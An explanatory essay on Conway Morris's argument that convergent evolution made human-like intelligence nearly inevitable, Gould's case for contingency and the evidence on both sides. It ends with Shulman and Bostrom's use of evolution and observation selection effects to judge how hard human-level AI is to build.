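# Simon Conway Morris's convergent evolution thesis and the question of how hard intelligence is to produce

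## Conway Morris's case that human-like intelligence was nearly inevitable

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of a similar trait in separate lineages. For example, sabre-toothed cats, which were placental mammals, and the thylacosmilids of South America, which belonged to the marsupial line, independently evolved the same kind of stabbing canines. Biologists agree that convergence happens, but they disagree about how much of evolution it governs and whether it makes the appearance of something like a human an expected outcome or a fluke.

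The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould turned that argument into a thought experiment in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding the tape of life to an early point, such as the Cambrian period a little over 500 million years ago, and letting it run again to see whether anything like humans would appear. Gould thought it almost certainly would not, because he saw evolution as highly contingent, with outcomes that depend on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. Much of his evidence came from the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of soft-bodied Cambrian animals. Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist who had helped do the detailed work on those fossils, later drew the opposite conclusion. In April 2026 Conway Morris won the Templeton Prize, and the John Templeton Foundation (2026) singled out convergence as his most distinctive contribution.

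Whether human-like intelligence was nearly inevitable matters to people who ask how hard artificial intelligence (AI) is to build. Some of them reason that engineers can probably produce what blind evolution produced, but that inference is much weaker if evolution needed extraordinary luck.

### From a vast space to a handful of solutions

Conway Morris (2003), in *Life's Solution*, begins with a calculation that seems to support Gould, taken from an essay by Temple Smith and Harold Morowitz. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and life uses 20 kinds, so a fairly short chain of 100 units has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. Smith and Morowitz then assume that only one chain in a million dissolves in water, and that only one in a million of those can do any chemical work. That still leaves about 10^118 candidates, far more than there are stars in the universe, and life on Earth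 has tried a minute fraction of them. Smith and Morowitz conclude that evolution must be inherently unpredictable. On that view, life on another planet should share almost nothing with life on Earth, even in its biochemistry.

Conway Morris replies that exact sequences are the wrong thing to count. Selection acts on what a protein does, and unrelated proteins have repeatedly evolved to do the same job, such as carrying oxygen or making the lens of an eye transparent. He extends the point from molecules to bodies and societies. In a 2004 review of *Life's Solution*, the philosopher Michael Ruse picks out the example of the wheel, which moves loads efficiently but which animals lack. Wheels need hard, flat ground, and most of the natural world is mud, sand or rubble, so an animal on wheels, though easy to imagine, would not work. In a 2004 symposium paper, *First Steps Towards Defining Galactic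 Niches*, Conway Morris made the general claim that practically all of the unoccupied space of possible organisms is "permanently uninhabitable".

The reasoning resembles estimating the number of fish in a pond by tagging them. If the same few fish keep coming up in the net, the pond probably holds few fish. Similarly, if separate lineages keep evolving the same few designs, there are probably few designs that work, and natural selection is good at finding them. The inference depends on the lineages having evolved these designs independently, and on counting the designs that evolved only once. *Life's Solution* has a five-page index of convergences, but a list of repeats alone is not enough to work out what proportion of evolution's inventions were repeated.

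Conway Morris also argues in the book from what he calls "inherency", the presence of a complex organ's raw materials before the organ itself evolves. The lancelet, a small fish-like animal close to the ancestry of the vertebrates, has a brain that is little more than a swelling at the front of its nerve cord, but molecular and microscopic work suggests that this swelling has regions equivalent to the three divisions of a vertebrate brain. The crystallins, which make lenses transparent, had other functions long before lenses existed. If evolution mostly reuses existing parts, complex organs need fewer lucky inventions than they appear to. In *Inevitable Humans*, the philosopher Holmes Rolston (2005) drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argued that evolution is least predictable when it puts old parts to new uses, since nothing about a heat-shock protein suggests a future eye.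 Both readings fit the lancelet, because the raw materials show that a brain was within reach but not that one had to evolve.

### The camera eye

Conway Morris's standard example is the camera eye, in which a lens focuses light on a retina at the back of a chamber. Humans and octopuses both have one. He explained in an interview for *Why Are We Here* that their last common ancestor was probably a worm-like creature that lived 500 to 600 million years ago and had simple eye-spots at best. The vertebrate and mollusc lineages then evolved camera eyes independently. The two versions differ in some details, such as the vertebrate retina having its wiring on the side the light comes from, but their general arrangement is the same. Conway Morris counts about seven independent origins of this arrangement, including in jellyfish.

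The eye also illustrates what he means by a limited menu. The compound eye, with its many small lenses, has evolved at least four times and suits a fly well, but it scales badly. In *Life - just as we know it* (2003), an article for the *Times Higher Education*, he wrote that a compound eye would have to be more than a metre wide to match the acuity of a human eye. A large animal that needs sharp sight therefore has essentially one good option, the camera eye, and he predicts that intelligent aliens, if there were any, would have camera eyes too.

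The repeated evolution of camera eyes is about as good as evidence for convergence gets, because we can work out from optics alone why they outperform compound eyes at that size. Nobody has a comparable theory of why general reasoning should be among the few solutions to some problem that animals face.

### From parts to a person

Conway Morris's 2003 article lists the main properties a humanoid needs: warm-bloodedness, sophisticated vocalisation, walking on two legs, cultural transmission, tool-making and intelligence. He says that all of them are convergent. His favourite example is dolphins, which resemble apes in intelligence and in the way their societies form and re-form, even though they live in a medium very different from a forest. Elephants and sperm whales both evolved societies led by females, and ants farmed long before people did. The book's main theme, in a passage that Rolston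 quotes, is that since all the principal human properties are convergent, sooner or later "'we' as a biological property will emerge". Conway Morris adds that the planet has about a billion habitable years left for this to happen. He suggests that if humans had never walked out of Africa, some tool-carrying counterpart would have walked out of South America.

The repeated evolution of each component of human-like intelligence does not show that the components evolve together. Dolphins have large brains and complex social lives but no hands, and farming ants have tiny brains. Suppose, for illustration, that six traits each appear in one suitable lineage in ten, independently of one another. All six would then occur together in one lineage in a million. The real odds are surely better, because the traits are not independent. A social animal with grasping hands, for example, gets more use out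 of a bigger brain. Conway Morris's case depends on how much better the odds are, and a catalogue of separate convergences cannot settle that.

Critics have challenged this case on several grounds. In *Paleobiologist Simon Conway Morris gives evidence for God from evolution* (2012), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne objected that complex human intelligence is a one-off, like the elephant's trunk, and therefore not an example of convergence. Rolston doubted the proposed precursors, remarking that leafcutter ants tending fungus bear no serious resemblance to people who teach their children to select seed and plough. Ruse questioned Conway Morris's apparent assumption that a niche for conscious, cultural animals already existed. The geneticist Richard Lewontin had argued that organisms make their niches as much as they find them. If so, there may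 have been no such niche until humans created it.

Conway Morris was more cautious when writing for specialists than in newspapers. In the 2004 paper, he describes the whole idea as a research programme, not a definitive conclusion. He admits that no one can yet connect the levels the argument spans, from proteins up to cultures. He also raises the problem of preemption (his word is "incumbency"), in which the first species to fill a niche blocks later arrivals, and allows that humans may be a severe case of it.

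### Two probabilities

The subtitle of *Life's Solution*, *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*, combines two claims about probability. Conway Morris thought that a given planet was very unlikely ever to have complex life, but that complex life, once present, was almost certain to lead to something like human intelligence. The book's chapters on loneliness cover the oddities of the Earth, such as its size, its large Moon, and Jupiter's influence on passing comets, and how little chemists understand about the origin of life. The chance of finding intelligent aliens depends on both probabilities multiplied together, but the difficulty of producing intelligence depends only on the second. Intelligence could therefore evolve easily wherever complex life exists, even in a universe almost empty of life.

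He has not always argued from the same starting point. In the 2003 article human-like intelligence is "pre-ordained from the evolution of the first cell". This is a far stronger claim because it includes the origin of the eukaryotic cell, the complex kind with a nucleus, from which all plants, fungi and animals descend. Rolston pointed out that this origin depended on the capture of the bacteria that became mitochondria, the cell's power units, which biologists consider a singular event. Conway Morris (2022), in *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*, answers that evolution habitually reuses what it has, and that simpler cells already had the proteins essential for the complex cell's internal skeleton. The availability of these parts makes the step possible, but it is weak evidence about how long the step should take.

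Conway Morris's claim that we are alone has since become harder to hold in its original form. Astronomers have found many planets, and by the time of his 2015 book, *The Runes of Evolution*, he thought that even if things turned out right only one time in a hundred, there should be a great many intelligences. "We should not be alone, but all the evidence suggests we are," he said, as reported in The Week's *Human-like aliens 'almost certainly' exist, says evolutionary biologist*. The 2022 paper adds that many planetary systems are billions of years older than the Sun's, and that a civilisation might cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, so visitors should have arrived long ago. He finds the usual explanations unconvincing and wonders whether the universe is something other than brute matter. He does not draw the more obvious conclusion that, if suitable planets are common and nobody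 has come, some step between a bare planet and a travelling civilisation is improbable. The evolution of human-level intelligence from animals is one candidate. The absence of visitors cannot show which step is improbable, but it is harder to reconcile with the word "inevitable" than it was when suitable planets looked scarce.

### The asteroid

The usual counterexample is the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago. Without it, the argument goes, the dinosaurs would have survived, mammals would have stayed small, and people would never have evolved. Conway Morris disagrees. Mammals were already diversifying well before the impact, and some were big enough to eat young dinosaurs. In his scenario, the asteroid misses, but the planet still cools tens of millions of years later (about 20 million in his 2003 account and 30 million in his 2022 account) and ice forms at the poles. Large reptiles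 do poorly in the cold, so warm-blooded mammals and birds take over the temperate and polar regions. Primates, whose ancestors were already present, evolve larger brains and more dexterous hands, start making tools, and eventually hunt the dinosaurs until few remain. On this account, the impact brought the rise of the mammals forward by roughly 50 million years but changed nothing else of importance. His emphasis has shifted slightly, from writing in 2003 that mass extinctions "only postpone, they cannot cancel" to describing them by 2022 as a positive force that speeds up what was coming.

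Fossils support the part about mammals before the impact, but the rest is a plausible story that can't be tested. It also doesn't matter to Conway Morris whether mammals are the ones to become intelligent. When the physicist Sean Carroll asked on the podcast Mindscape (2022) whether dinosaurs might have become the tool-users instead, Conway Morris answered that in a sense they had, as birds, and added, "I don't actually care who does it." That makes his position harder to refute by pointing to any one accident, since he can always propose another lineage. It also means that his argument depends on the general claim that some lineage will evolve human-like intelligence, and his later work makes that claim harder to support.

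### The gulf between human and animal minds

In *From Extraterrestrials to Animal Minds* (2022), Conway Morris attacked six "myths" of evolution, including the idea that animal minds are lesser versions of human ones. He accepts that humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor but denies that any living nonhuman animal reasons about causes.

Conway Morris's best-known evidence comes from crows. When experimenters float food out of reach in a tube of water, the birds learn to drop in stones until the water rises, as in Aesop's fable. A harder version uses several tubes, two of which connect out of sight beneath the floor, so that stones dropped in one raise the water in the other. He writes that a child soon figures out which arrangement works, while a crow succeeds only by laborious trial and error and, it appears, never understands why.

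In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014) found that New Caledonian crows preferred water to sand, sinking objects to floating ones, solid objects to hollow ones and a high water level to a low one. The birds failed with the hidden U-tube, and the researchers called their understanding "sophisticated, but incomplete". Four months later, in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014) altered the apparatus and recorded the first U-tube success by any non-human animal. They did not take this as evidence that the birds had inferred a hidden mechanism. Conway Morris's flat "never" was therefore eight years out of date when he used it, though his interpretation of what the crows lack still stands.

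The comparison with children also needs care. Logan and colleagues put crows, rooks and jays at about the level of children under seven on the basic stone-dropping task, and children aged four to seven also seem to need around five trials to learn which option works, according to *Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop's Fable tasks*. But *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* reports that preferences for particular objects affect the crows' choices but not the children's, which suggests that some of the birds' correct choices depend less on understanding physics than they seem to.

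Conway Morris's other main example is teaching. He says that animals learn but never teach, because a teacher has to grasp what is in the pupil's mind. A young chimpanzee sits beside its mother while she cracks nuts with a stone and needs about three years to pick up the skill, and she never corrects it. But *Tool transfers are a form of teaching among chimpanzees* (Musgrave, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) describes wild chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, handing termite-fishing probes to learners. The donors then fished and ate less, and the recipients fished and ate more. This meets the working definition of teaching in animal behaviour: the act takes place in front of a learner, puts the teacher at a disadvantage and improves the learner's performance. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* reports that mothers at Goualougo hand over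 tools as much as five to eight times more often than mothers at Gombe in Tanzania, where the fishing technique is simpler. Researchers know little about how common such teaching is across Africa.

Conway Morris answers with the example of meerkats, which bring their pups dead scorpions, then disarmed ones, then live ones. The adults are responding to the pups' calls, and if experimenters play the wrong calls, they bring the wrong scorpions. Behaviour can therefore meet the biologists' working definition of teaching without any insight into the pupil. This is a fair point, and it shows that the two sides mean different things by "teaching". His "never" is false under the biologists' definition and may be true under his own, but nobody has a good test for the latter in a wild chimpanzee.

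The gulf fits poorly with *Life's Solution* (2003), although that book already speaks of an "immense gulf of differences" between chimpanzees and people. Rolston noticed at the time that it describes humans as both on a continuum with other cultural animals and "utterly different" from them. But the book emphasized the continuum more. It described dolphins and bonobos as "poised on the threshold of articulation" and treated them as evidence that human intelligence was emerging in several lineages at once. If no dolphin, ape or crow has any rationality, then they have converged on something else, and the trait Conway Morris wants to show was inevitable has evolved only once. His premise that all the principal human properties are convergent would then fail for the property that matters most.

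Conway Morris could still be right that humans were bound to appear. Perhaps clever, social, dexterous animals are common enough, and the last step from there is short and quick. But that argument needs an account of the last step, and he offers none. He considers bigger brains, a chance mutation and larger populations all circular explanations, and when Carroll asked whether neuroscience might one day locate the change in the brain, he said "Not a hope." The geologist Jonathan Clarke (2022) liked much of the book but found this chapter weaker because it doesn't explain how human minds appeared if humans evolved from earlier primates.

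Coyne and Ruse both connect the inevitability thesis to Conway Morris's Christianity, and Coyne charges that a devout believer could not accept humans as an accident. Conway Morris rejects intelligent design and says only that he looks for congruence between the history of life and Christian tradition. A religious motive would not weaken the evidence for convergence in cases like the octopus eye. His religion bears more on his approach to the gulf between human and animal minds, where he suggests asking how humans became storytellers with a sense of the transcendent rather than running more experiments. Whatever its merits as theology, this approach gives no estimate of how often evolution would produce human-like minds.

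## The case for contingency, and what counts as independent evolution

In *Wonderful Life*, Gould wrote that if the human mind came from only one of many possible sets of Cambrian survivors, we "would probably never arise again", even in a thousand replays of the tape of life. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, read this as a claim about frequency, that almost none of the histories life could have had would contain us. Gould's argument therefore doesn't need evolution to be random or lawless, because ordinary causes can lead to an outcome that almost no other history would have reached.

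### The Cambrian lottery

The argument starts from the variety of the Burgess Shale animals. Gould thought that the Cambrian seas held more basic body plans than exist today, and that most of them died out without descendants. This reversed the usual textbook picture, in which a few simple forms branched into many. *Opabinia*, which had five eyes and a nozzle at the front of its head, impressed him so much that he wanted to name his book about the fossils after it.

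He also argued that no biologist observing these animals at the time could have predicted which would survive, whether from their complexity, specialisation or ecological prominence. He imagined a case in which ten designs out of a hundred survive. If they survive because their anatomy is better, the same ten survive in every replay, but if they survive by luck, there are more than 17 trillion possible sets of ten, and each replay produces a different one. Gould favoured luck because catastrophes change which traits help an animal survive. When a pond dries up, for example, the best swimmers die and the lungfish lives because of a feature that its ancestors evolved for some other use.

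Later evolution depended on which lineages survived. Gould ended the book with *Pikaia*, a small Burgess animal that was either an ancestor of the vertebrates or a close relative of one. If *Pikaia* had died out, he argued, there would have been no sharks, robins or orangutans. He made similar points about the lobe-finned fishes, which gave rise to all four-limbed land animals, and about the extinction of the dinosaurs. Even if history had included only ten such events, each with a 50% chance of turning out as it did, all ten would turn out the same way in only about one replay in a thousand.

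This argument is hard to fault as applied to *Homo sapiens*, and Conway Morris doesn't dispute it. But the multiplication gives the odds of only one particular path. The odds of reaching something similar by any path could be much higher, and the argument about forks doesn't establish how many other paths there are.

### What the reclassified fossils changed

Conway Morris's own 1977 reconstruction of *Hallucigenia* was so peculiar that Gould wondered whether the fossil was part of a larger animal. In 1991 Lars Ramsköld and Hou Xianguang showed that the reconstruction was upside down and that the animal probably belonged with the velvet worms, which still live in tropical forests. Palaeontologists have since placed many of the other odd animals on early, extinct branches of lineages that lead to living groups. Conway Morris had once thought that these animals belonged to no living lineage,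 but *Why Evolution Is True* notes that he changed his mind after looking more closely at the fossils.

The reclassification weakened Gould's first premise, since fewer entirely separate lineages were lost than he had believed. Powell and Mariscal give two reasons why it doesn't settle the dispute. First, the new classifications are based on the features an animal shares with living groups and leave out the unique combinations that caught Gould's attention, so a relative of the velvet worms can still have had a body unlike anything alive now. Second, they argue that the opposing view also requires early variety, because if the best designs win in every replay, there must have been many designs to beat. The second argument is less convincing, since Conway Morris could answer that the range was narrow because few designs work at all, and that selection removed the others before they became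 common enough to leave fossils.

*Pikaia* also matters less than it did in 1989. In 1999 Degan Shu, Conway Morris and colleagues described two fish-like vertebrates from Chengjiang, a Chinese deposit roughly ten million years older than the Burgess Shale. A replay without vertebrates would therefore have to lose several lineages, not just one small animal in one sea. That could still happen, but it would take more bad luck than Gould's epilogue suggests.

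Conway Morris set out his case against Gould in *The Crucible of Creation* (1998), and the two debated it in the magazine *Natural History* the same year. Conway Morris granted that individual histories are full of contingency but thought this mattered little, because there are only so many ways of doing something. For example, animals as different as squid, newts and whales swim by a handful of methods.

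A graduate student, Blair Hedges, had already put a version of this argument to Gould in 1986, when he wrote to him about predictable evolution among close relatives. Gould answered on a sticky note, which Anole Annals' *Stephen Jay Gould On Replicated Adaptive Radiation In Anoles* (2013) reproduces. He agreed with the example but told Hedges that "the scale is all wrong", since his claim concerned "the much higher level of designs themselves". He makes the same concession in *Wonderful Life*, where he writes that physical laws set the channels in which bodies evolve, but that the channels are so broad that nearly everything interesting happens inside them.

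Powell and Mariscal object that Gould never explains why the channels are less interesting than the details. The objection is important for the evolution of intelligence because a reasoning, tool-making animal with eight arms and no backbone would support Conway Morris's thesis without contradicting Gould's claim about vertebrates. The two men disagree about intelligence only if intelligence is a detail that depends on one body plan, and Gould's fossils can't show whether it is. In *Contingency and Convergence*, a review of Conway Morris's book, Foote asked how we can know which features were inevitable and which were contingent.

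### Replaying the tape with bacteria

Microbiologists can rerun evolution in bacteria, though nobody can rerun the Cambrian. Conway Morris (2010) explains in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* that bacteria suit such experiments because they reproduce very fast, experimenters can keep many isolated lines, and frozen samples of earlier generations amount to a complete fossil record.

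Richard Lenski began the best-known experiment of this kind in 1988. He founded twelve populations from the same strain of *Escherichia coli* and fed them a small ration of glucose each day. The growth medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, or 15 years, one population evolved the ability to use citrate in the presence of oxygen. The citrate-eaters took over their flask and diversified. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 30 years the other eleven populations had still not evolved this ability.

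Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski wanted to know why citrate use took so long to evolve. The trait might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have struck any population at any time, or the successful population might have first picked up other mutations that put the trait within reach. In a test reported in 2008, they restarted the population from frozen samples of different ages and waited for citrate use to evolve again. If a single rare mutation were enough, old samples should have done as well as recent ones. Instead, the trait re-evolved only from samples taken at about generation 20,000 or later. Something in the population's earlier history had made citrate use easier to evolve, long before any cell could eat citrate.

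Later genetic changes can depend on earlier ones when mutations interact. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that this dependence would not arise if every mutation had the same effect whatever else was in the genome. When a mutation helps only in combination with certain others, the order of events matters. Leon and colleagues add that the bacteria had to keep their potential to evolve the innovation until competition subsided.

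In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich selected directly for bacteria that could live on citrate and obtained 46 independent mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. They concluded that the long delay in Lenski's experiment was an artefact of its conditions.

Their result doesn't overturn the replays, because the frozen samples did differ in what they could evolve under Lenski's regime. But it weakens the inference that a trait must be very difficult to evolve if only one population in twelve evolved it, since the same change took about 31,500 generations under one regime and as few as 12 under another. Natural environments, like Lenski's experiment, may lack the conditions that bring a trait on quickly. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency*, a later study of starving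 bacteria, found both patterns together. All these experiments also start from a cell that already has most of the machinery it needs. Powell and Mariscal doubt that they reveal much about changes in animal bodies over hundreds of millions of years.

### Counting the failures

Convergences in the wild cover those timescales, but a list of them doesn't show how many lineages could have evolved a trait and didn't. Forty independent origins would suggest that a trait is likely to evolve if fifty lineages had the opportunity, but not if fifty thousand did.

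In *Simon Conway Morris's new book on evolutionary convergence* (2015), a post on Why Evolution Is True, Coyne argues that failures of convergence are at least as common as convergences, and that we overlook them because the species in question don't exist. His example is Australia, where marsupials evolved for a long time in isolation. They produced moles, gliders and a wolf-like hunter that closely resemble placental mammals elsewhere, but no bat, giraffe or elephant, and nothing with the intelligence of a primate. Conway Morris has claimed that some form of life will fill every niche given enough time and resources, which Coyne had already called erroneous in *does evolutionary convergence prove god* (2011).

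Some of the Australian gaps are better evidence than others. Placental bats flew to Australia more than 50 million years ago, and may have prevented a marsupial bat from evolving. One of Coyne's readers pointed out that Australian possums look rather like lemurs, and that the striped possum digs grubs out of bark much as the aye-aye of Madagascar does, but agreed that no marsupial resembles an ape. That gap is real, although Australia is only one trial, and a fairly small one.

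Powell and Mariscal consider a harder case for Conway Morris, because it involves his favourite example, the eye. Most of the roughly 70 lineages with simple eyespots have never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. They answer that Gould's thesis is about whether an outcome would occur at all in other histories of life, and an outcome can be rare in each lineage but common across histories. Suppose each of 70 lineages had only a one in twenty chance of evolving a lens. Nearly all would fail, yet at least one would succeed in about 97 of 100 histories. A few well-documented successes can therefore count heavily against Gould's thesis despite many failures.

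They also doubt that anyone can reliably count the failures. A flatworm that spends its life under a stone may gain nothing from sharper sight, in which case its eyespots don't count as a failure to evolve a camera eye. To work out how often a trait evolves when it could, a biologist would have to know which lineages would have benefited from it and were able to evolve it.

This is a good reply for eyes, which have evolved enough times to give at least a rough idea of the rate. Coyne's objection is most damaging for traits that have evolved only once, such as human-level intelligence. The reply doesn't help there, because a single success is compatible with almost any rate.

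### When the parts are inherited

The reply also assumes that the successes were independent. On several Caribbean islands, anole lizards have evolved the same set of body types, each suited to a particular part of a tree. Some biologists and philosophers treated the islands as replays of the tape and concluded that Gould was wrong. Powell and Mariscal consider the test invalid because the lizards on each island began with nearly the same body and the same process of development, and Gould would expect such animals to evolve similar forms.

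Powell and Mariscal call this "Gouldian repetition", in which selection keeps producing the same result because the lineages inherited the same developmental machinery, which could easily have been different. They reserve "true convergence" for the remaining cases. Even a trait that has evolved many times may depend on contingent conditions. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, one of the examples in *Life's Solution*, but on a planet without ants this would never happen. Drum-like ears are better evidence of true convergence. Insects have evolved them more than 20 times, and vertebrates evolved a similar structure with very different developmental machinery, as one would expect if the physics of sound leaves few options.

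Genetic evidence casts doubt on whether the camera eye is a case of true convergence. The last common ancestor of vertebrates and octopuses probably had both of the main kinds of light-sensitive cell, and animals as different as mice and flies use the gene PAX6 to start building an eye. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on the mouse version of the gene in parts of a fruit fly where it is normally silent, and the fly grew extra eyes on its legs and wings. Eyes may therefore have evolved many times because the common ancestor had passed down most of the instructions for building them.

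But the extra eyes were compound eyes, like the fly's own. The mouse gene had triggered the growth of an eye, and the fly's genes had determined what sort. Powell and Mariscal likewise conclude from gene-manipulation studies that PAX6 isn't responsible for the particular arrangement of lens and retina that makes a squid's eye resemble ours. The light-sensitive cells are a more serious problem, because they may have evolved only once, and nobody knows whether they would evolve again in a replay. So the evidence supports the claim that complex eyes are a robust outcome once animals have light-sensitive cells, but how likely life is to reach that starting point remains open.

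### Bird and mammal brains

The same test applies to brains. Crows and apes solve some similar problems, and their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago. Mammals do much of their complex processing in the neocortex, a sheet of six layers. Birds have no such sheet, and much of the corresponding region, the pallium, consists of clusters of cells. Anatomists have argued for more than a century over whether the two are versions of one inherited structure. Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 addressed the question using evidence from development and gene activity.

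Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared how chicks, geckos and mice build the circuits that process sight and sound. They tracked when and where the neurons form and which genes are active in them. The finished circuits of the chick and the mouse have similar functions, but their neurons form at different stages and in different parts of the developing brain. The team concluded that birds and mammals evolved this higher sensory processing independently.

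Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues catalogued the cell types of the chicken pallium and compared them with those of mice and reptiles. Most of the inhibitory neurons, which damp down the activity of other cells, were shared. The excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, were similar in regions resembling the amygdala but had diverged in most others. Nikolai Hecker and colleagues used deep learning to compare enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell switches on. They also found close matches among inhibitory neurons and mixed results among excitatory ones. Neurons in the mesopallium, a region of the bird brain, most closely matched those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

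That last match seems to favour inheritance over convergence, but it does not prove that the cells share a common origin. Zaremba found that two regions of the chicken's pallium start out in different places and become alike in their gene activity late in development, so cells in two species might also become alike from different origins.

Together, the papers suggest that birds and mammals inherited many of the same cell types and separately evolved similar circuits from them. This is good evidence that sophisticated brains can evolve more than once from the brain of an early land vertebrate. It is much weaker evidence about how likely that early brain was to evolve, since both lineages started with it.

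### Powell's middle position

Powell and Mariscal ask three things of any convergence: how detailed the resemblance is, how independent the machinery that produced it was, and how widespread the conditions it needs are. Streamlined swimmers need only water and a sturdy body, so they would probably appear in many replays of evolution, but their resemblance is too loose to count against Gould. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs are alike in far more detail, but both are vertebrates, so the machinery behind their resemblance was less independent. Image-forming eyes do well on all three criteria, which makes them some of the strongest evidence against Gould, though not decisive.

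Powell applied the approach to minds in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). He defends Gould's view of body plans, arguing that we have no good evidence that a replay of evolution would produce vertebrates or insects again. He disagrees with Gould about basic minds, those of animals that perceive objects in a surrounding world and act on them. Vertebrates, arthropods and the octopus's branch of the molluscs each evolved such minds, with very different bodies and with brains that evolved largely independently. Physics partly explains this, because animals can form an image of their surroundings from only a few kinds of energy, such as light and sound, and they need a brain to use those images. Powell does not extend this conclusion to human-level intelligence, for which there is no comparable set of independent cases.

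## How Shulman and Bostrom use convergence to judge the difficulty of AI

According to the evolutionary argument for AI, engineers can probably produce human intelligence because evolution did. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) used convergence in an early version of this argument, decades before *Life's Solution*. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, he noted that vertebrates and molluscs both include intelligent species, although their common ancestor was something like a hydra with a primitive nerve net. He described an octopus that pulled the cork out of a sunken fishbowl to reach the lobster inside, and elephants that stuffed mud into their bells before raiding a plantation for bananas at night. Since blind evolution had produced several such animals, Moravec had "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and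 insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

Two years later, Moravec (1978) turned this into a general rule in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. If something evolved naturally, he wrote, then designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". He thought the main obstacle was hardware, because computers then were up to a million times too slow to match human vision. A reader of the first essay disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), preserved in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. The reader saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would be adequate even with a billion times more processing power. Engineers can know from evolution's success that a solution exists without knowing what it is.

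The philosopher David Chalmers also defended the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, we can probably build human-level AI within centuries.

Carl Shulman, who researches the future of AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the inference from evolution to engineering more closely. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, divide the argument into four premises:

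1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then it was not hard for evolution to do so.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers to build human-level machine intelligence.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. The third requires some optimism about engineers, and the evidence for that optimism has to come from outside biology. But someone who is optimistic enough doesn't need the argument, since engineers might solve problems that defeat evolution. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides for a talk, Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are easier for people than for evolution.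 He treats evolution's success at solving a problem as an upper limit on the problem's difficulty.

Most of the paper is about the second premise, even though it looks almost too obvious to question. This discussion overlaps with the dispute between Conway Morris and Gould, although Shulman and Bostrom cite neither. They use the same kind of evidence as Conway Morris but draw a weaker conclusion, that convergence rules out some of the ways in which intelligence could have been extraordinarily hard to evolve.

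### Why our own existence is poor evidence

In his slides, Shulman accepts that the evolution of sonar on Earth is evidence that sonar is not absurdly hard to evolve, but he does not accept the same reasoning for human-level intelligence. If sonar were absurdly hard to evolve, we would probably be living on a planet without it, whereas we could not be living on a planet where intelligence had never evolved.

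The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain situations contain anyone to observe them. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with two scenarios. In the first, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the second, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces it. The observable universe probably has no more than about 10^24 planets, so in the second scenario we should expect to be alone in it. But if the whole universe is vast enough, intelligence will still evolve on a few planets. Every civilisation in either scenario will therefore find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, and can't tell from that alone which scenario it is in.

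The bias covers everything that had to happen for us to exist, including the origin of life, complex cells and nervous systems. The fact that humans evolved is therefore weak evidence for either side of the older dispute. Gould's imagined replays of the tape of life would avoid the problem, because a replay need not produce observers, but we have only the one history that produced us.

### Ten people or a thousand

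How far this bias undermines the second premise depends on how you should reason from the fact that you exist and are in a particular situation, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules for doing this.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all actual observers in your reference class, the set of observers from which you treat yourself as drawn. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you should take your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom use "SIA" for both rules together, since SIA adds a further step to SSA.

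In their example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. You know all this, and then discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under SSA, heads and tails are equally likely before you see your room number. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Finding yourself there is therefore 100 times more likely under heads, and the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 100/101. This assumes that your reference class includes the people in the higher-numbered rooms. If it includes only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

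Under SIA, you start with a probability of 1/101 for heads before you look at the door, because tails would create 100 times as many people in your position. Learning that you are in the first ten rooms then favours heads by a factor of 100, as it did under SSA. The two factors cancel, so the probability of heads is 1/2. The choice of reference class no longer matters much either, because a larger class includes more observers but makes your own situation less typical, and these effects offset each other.

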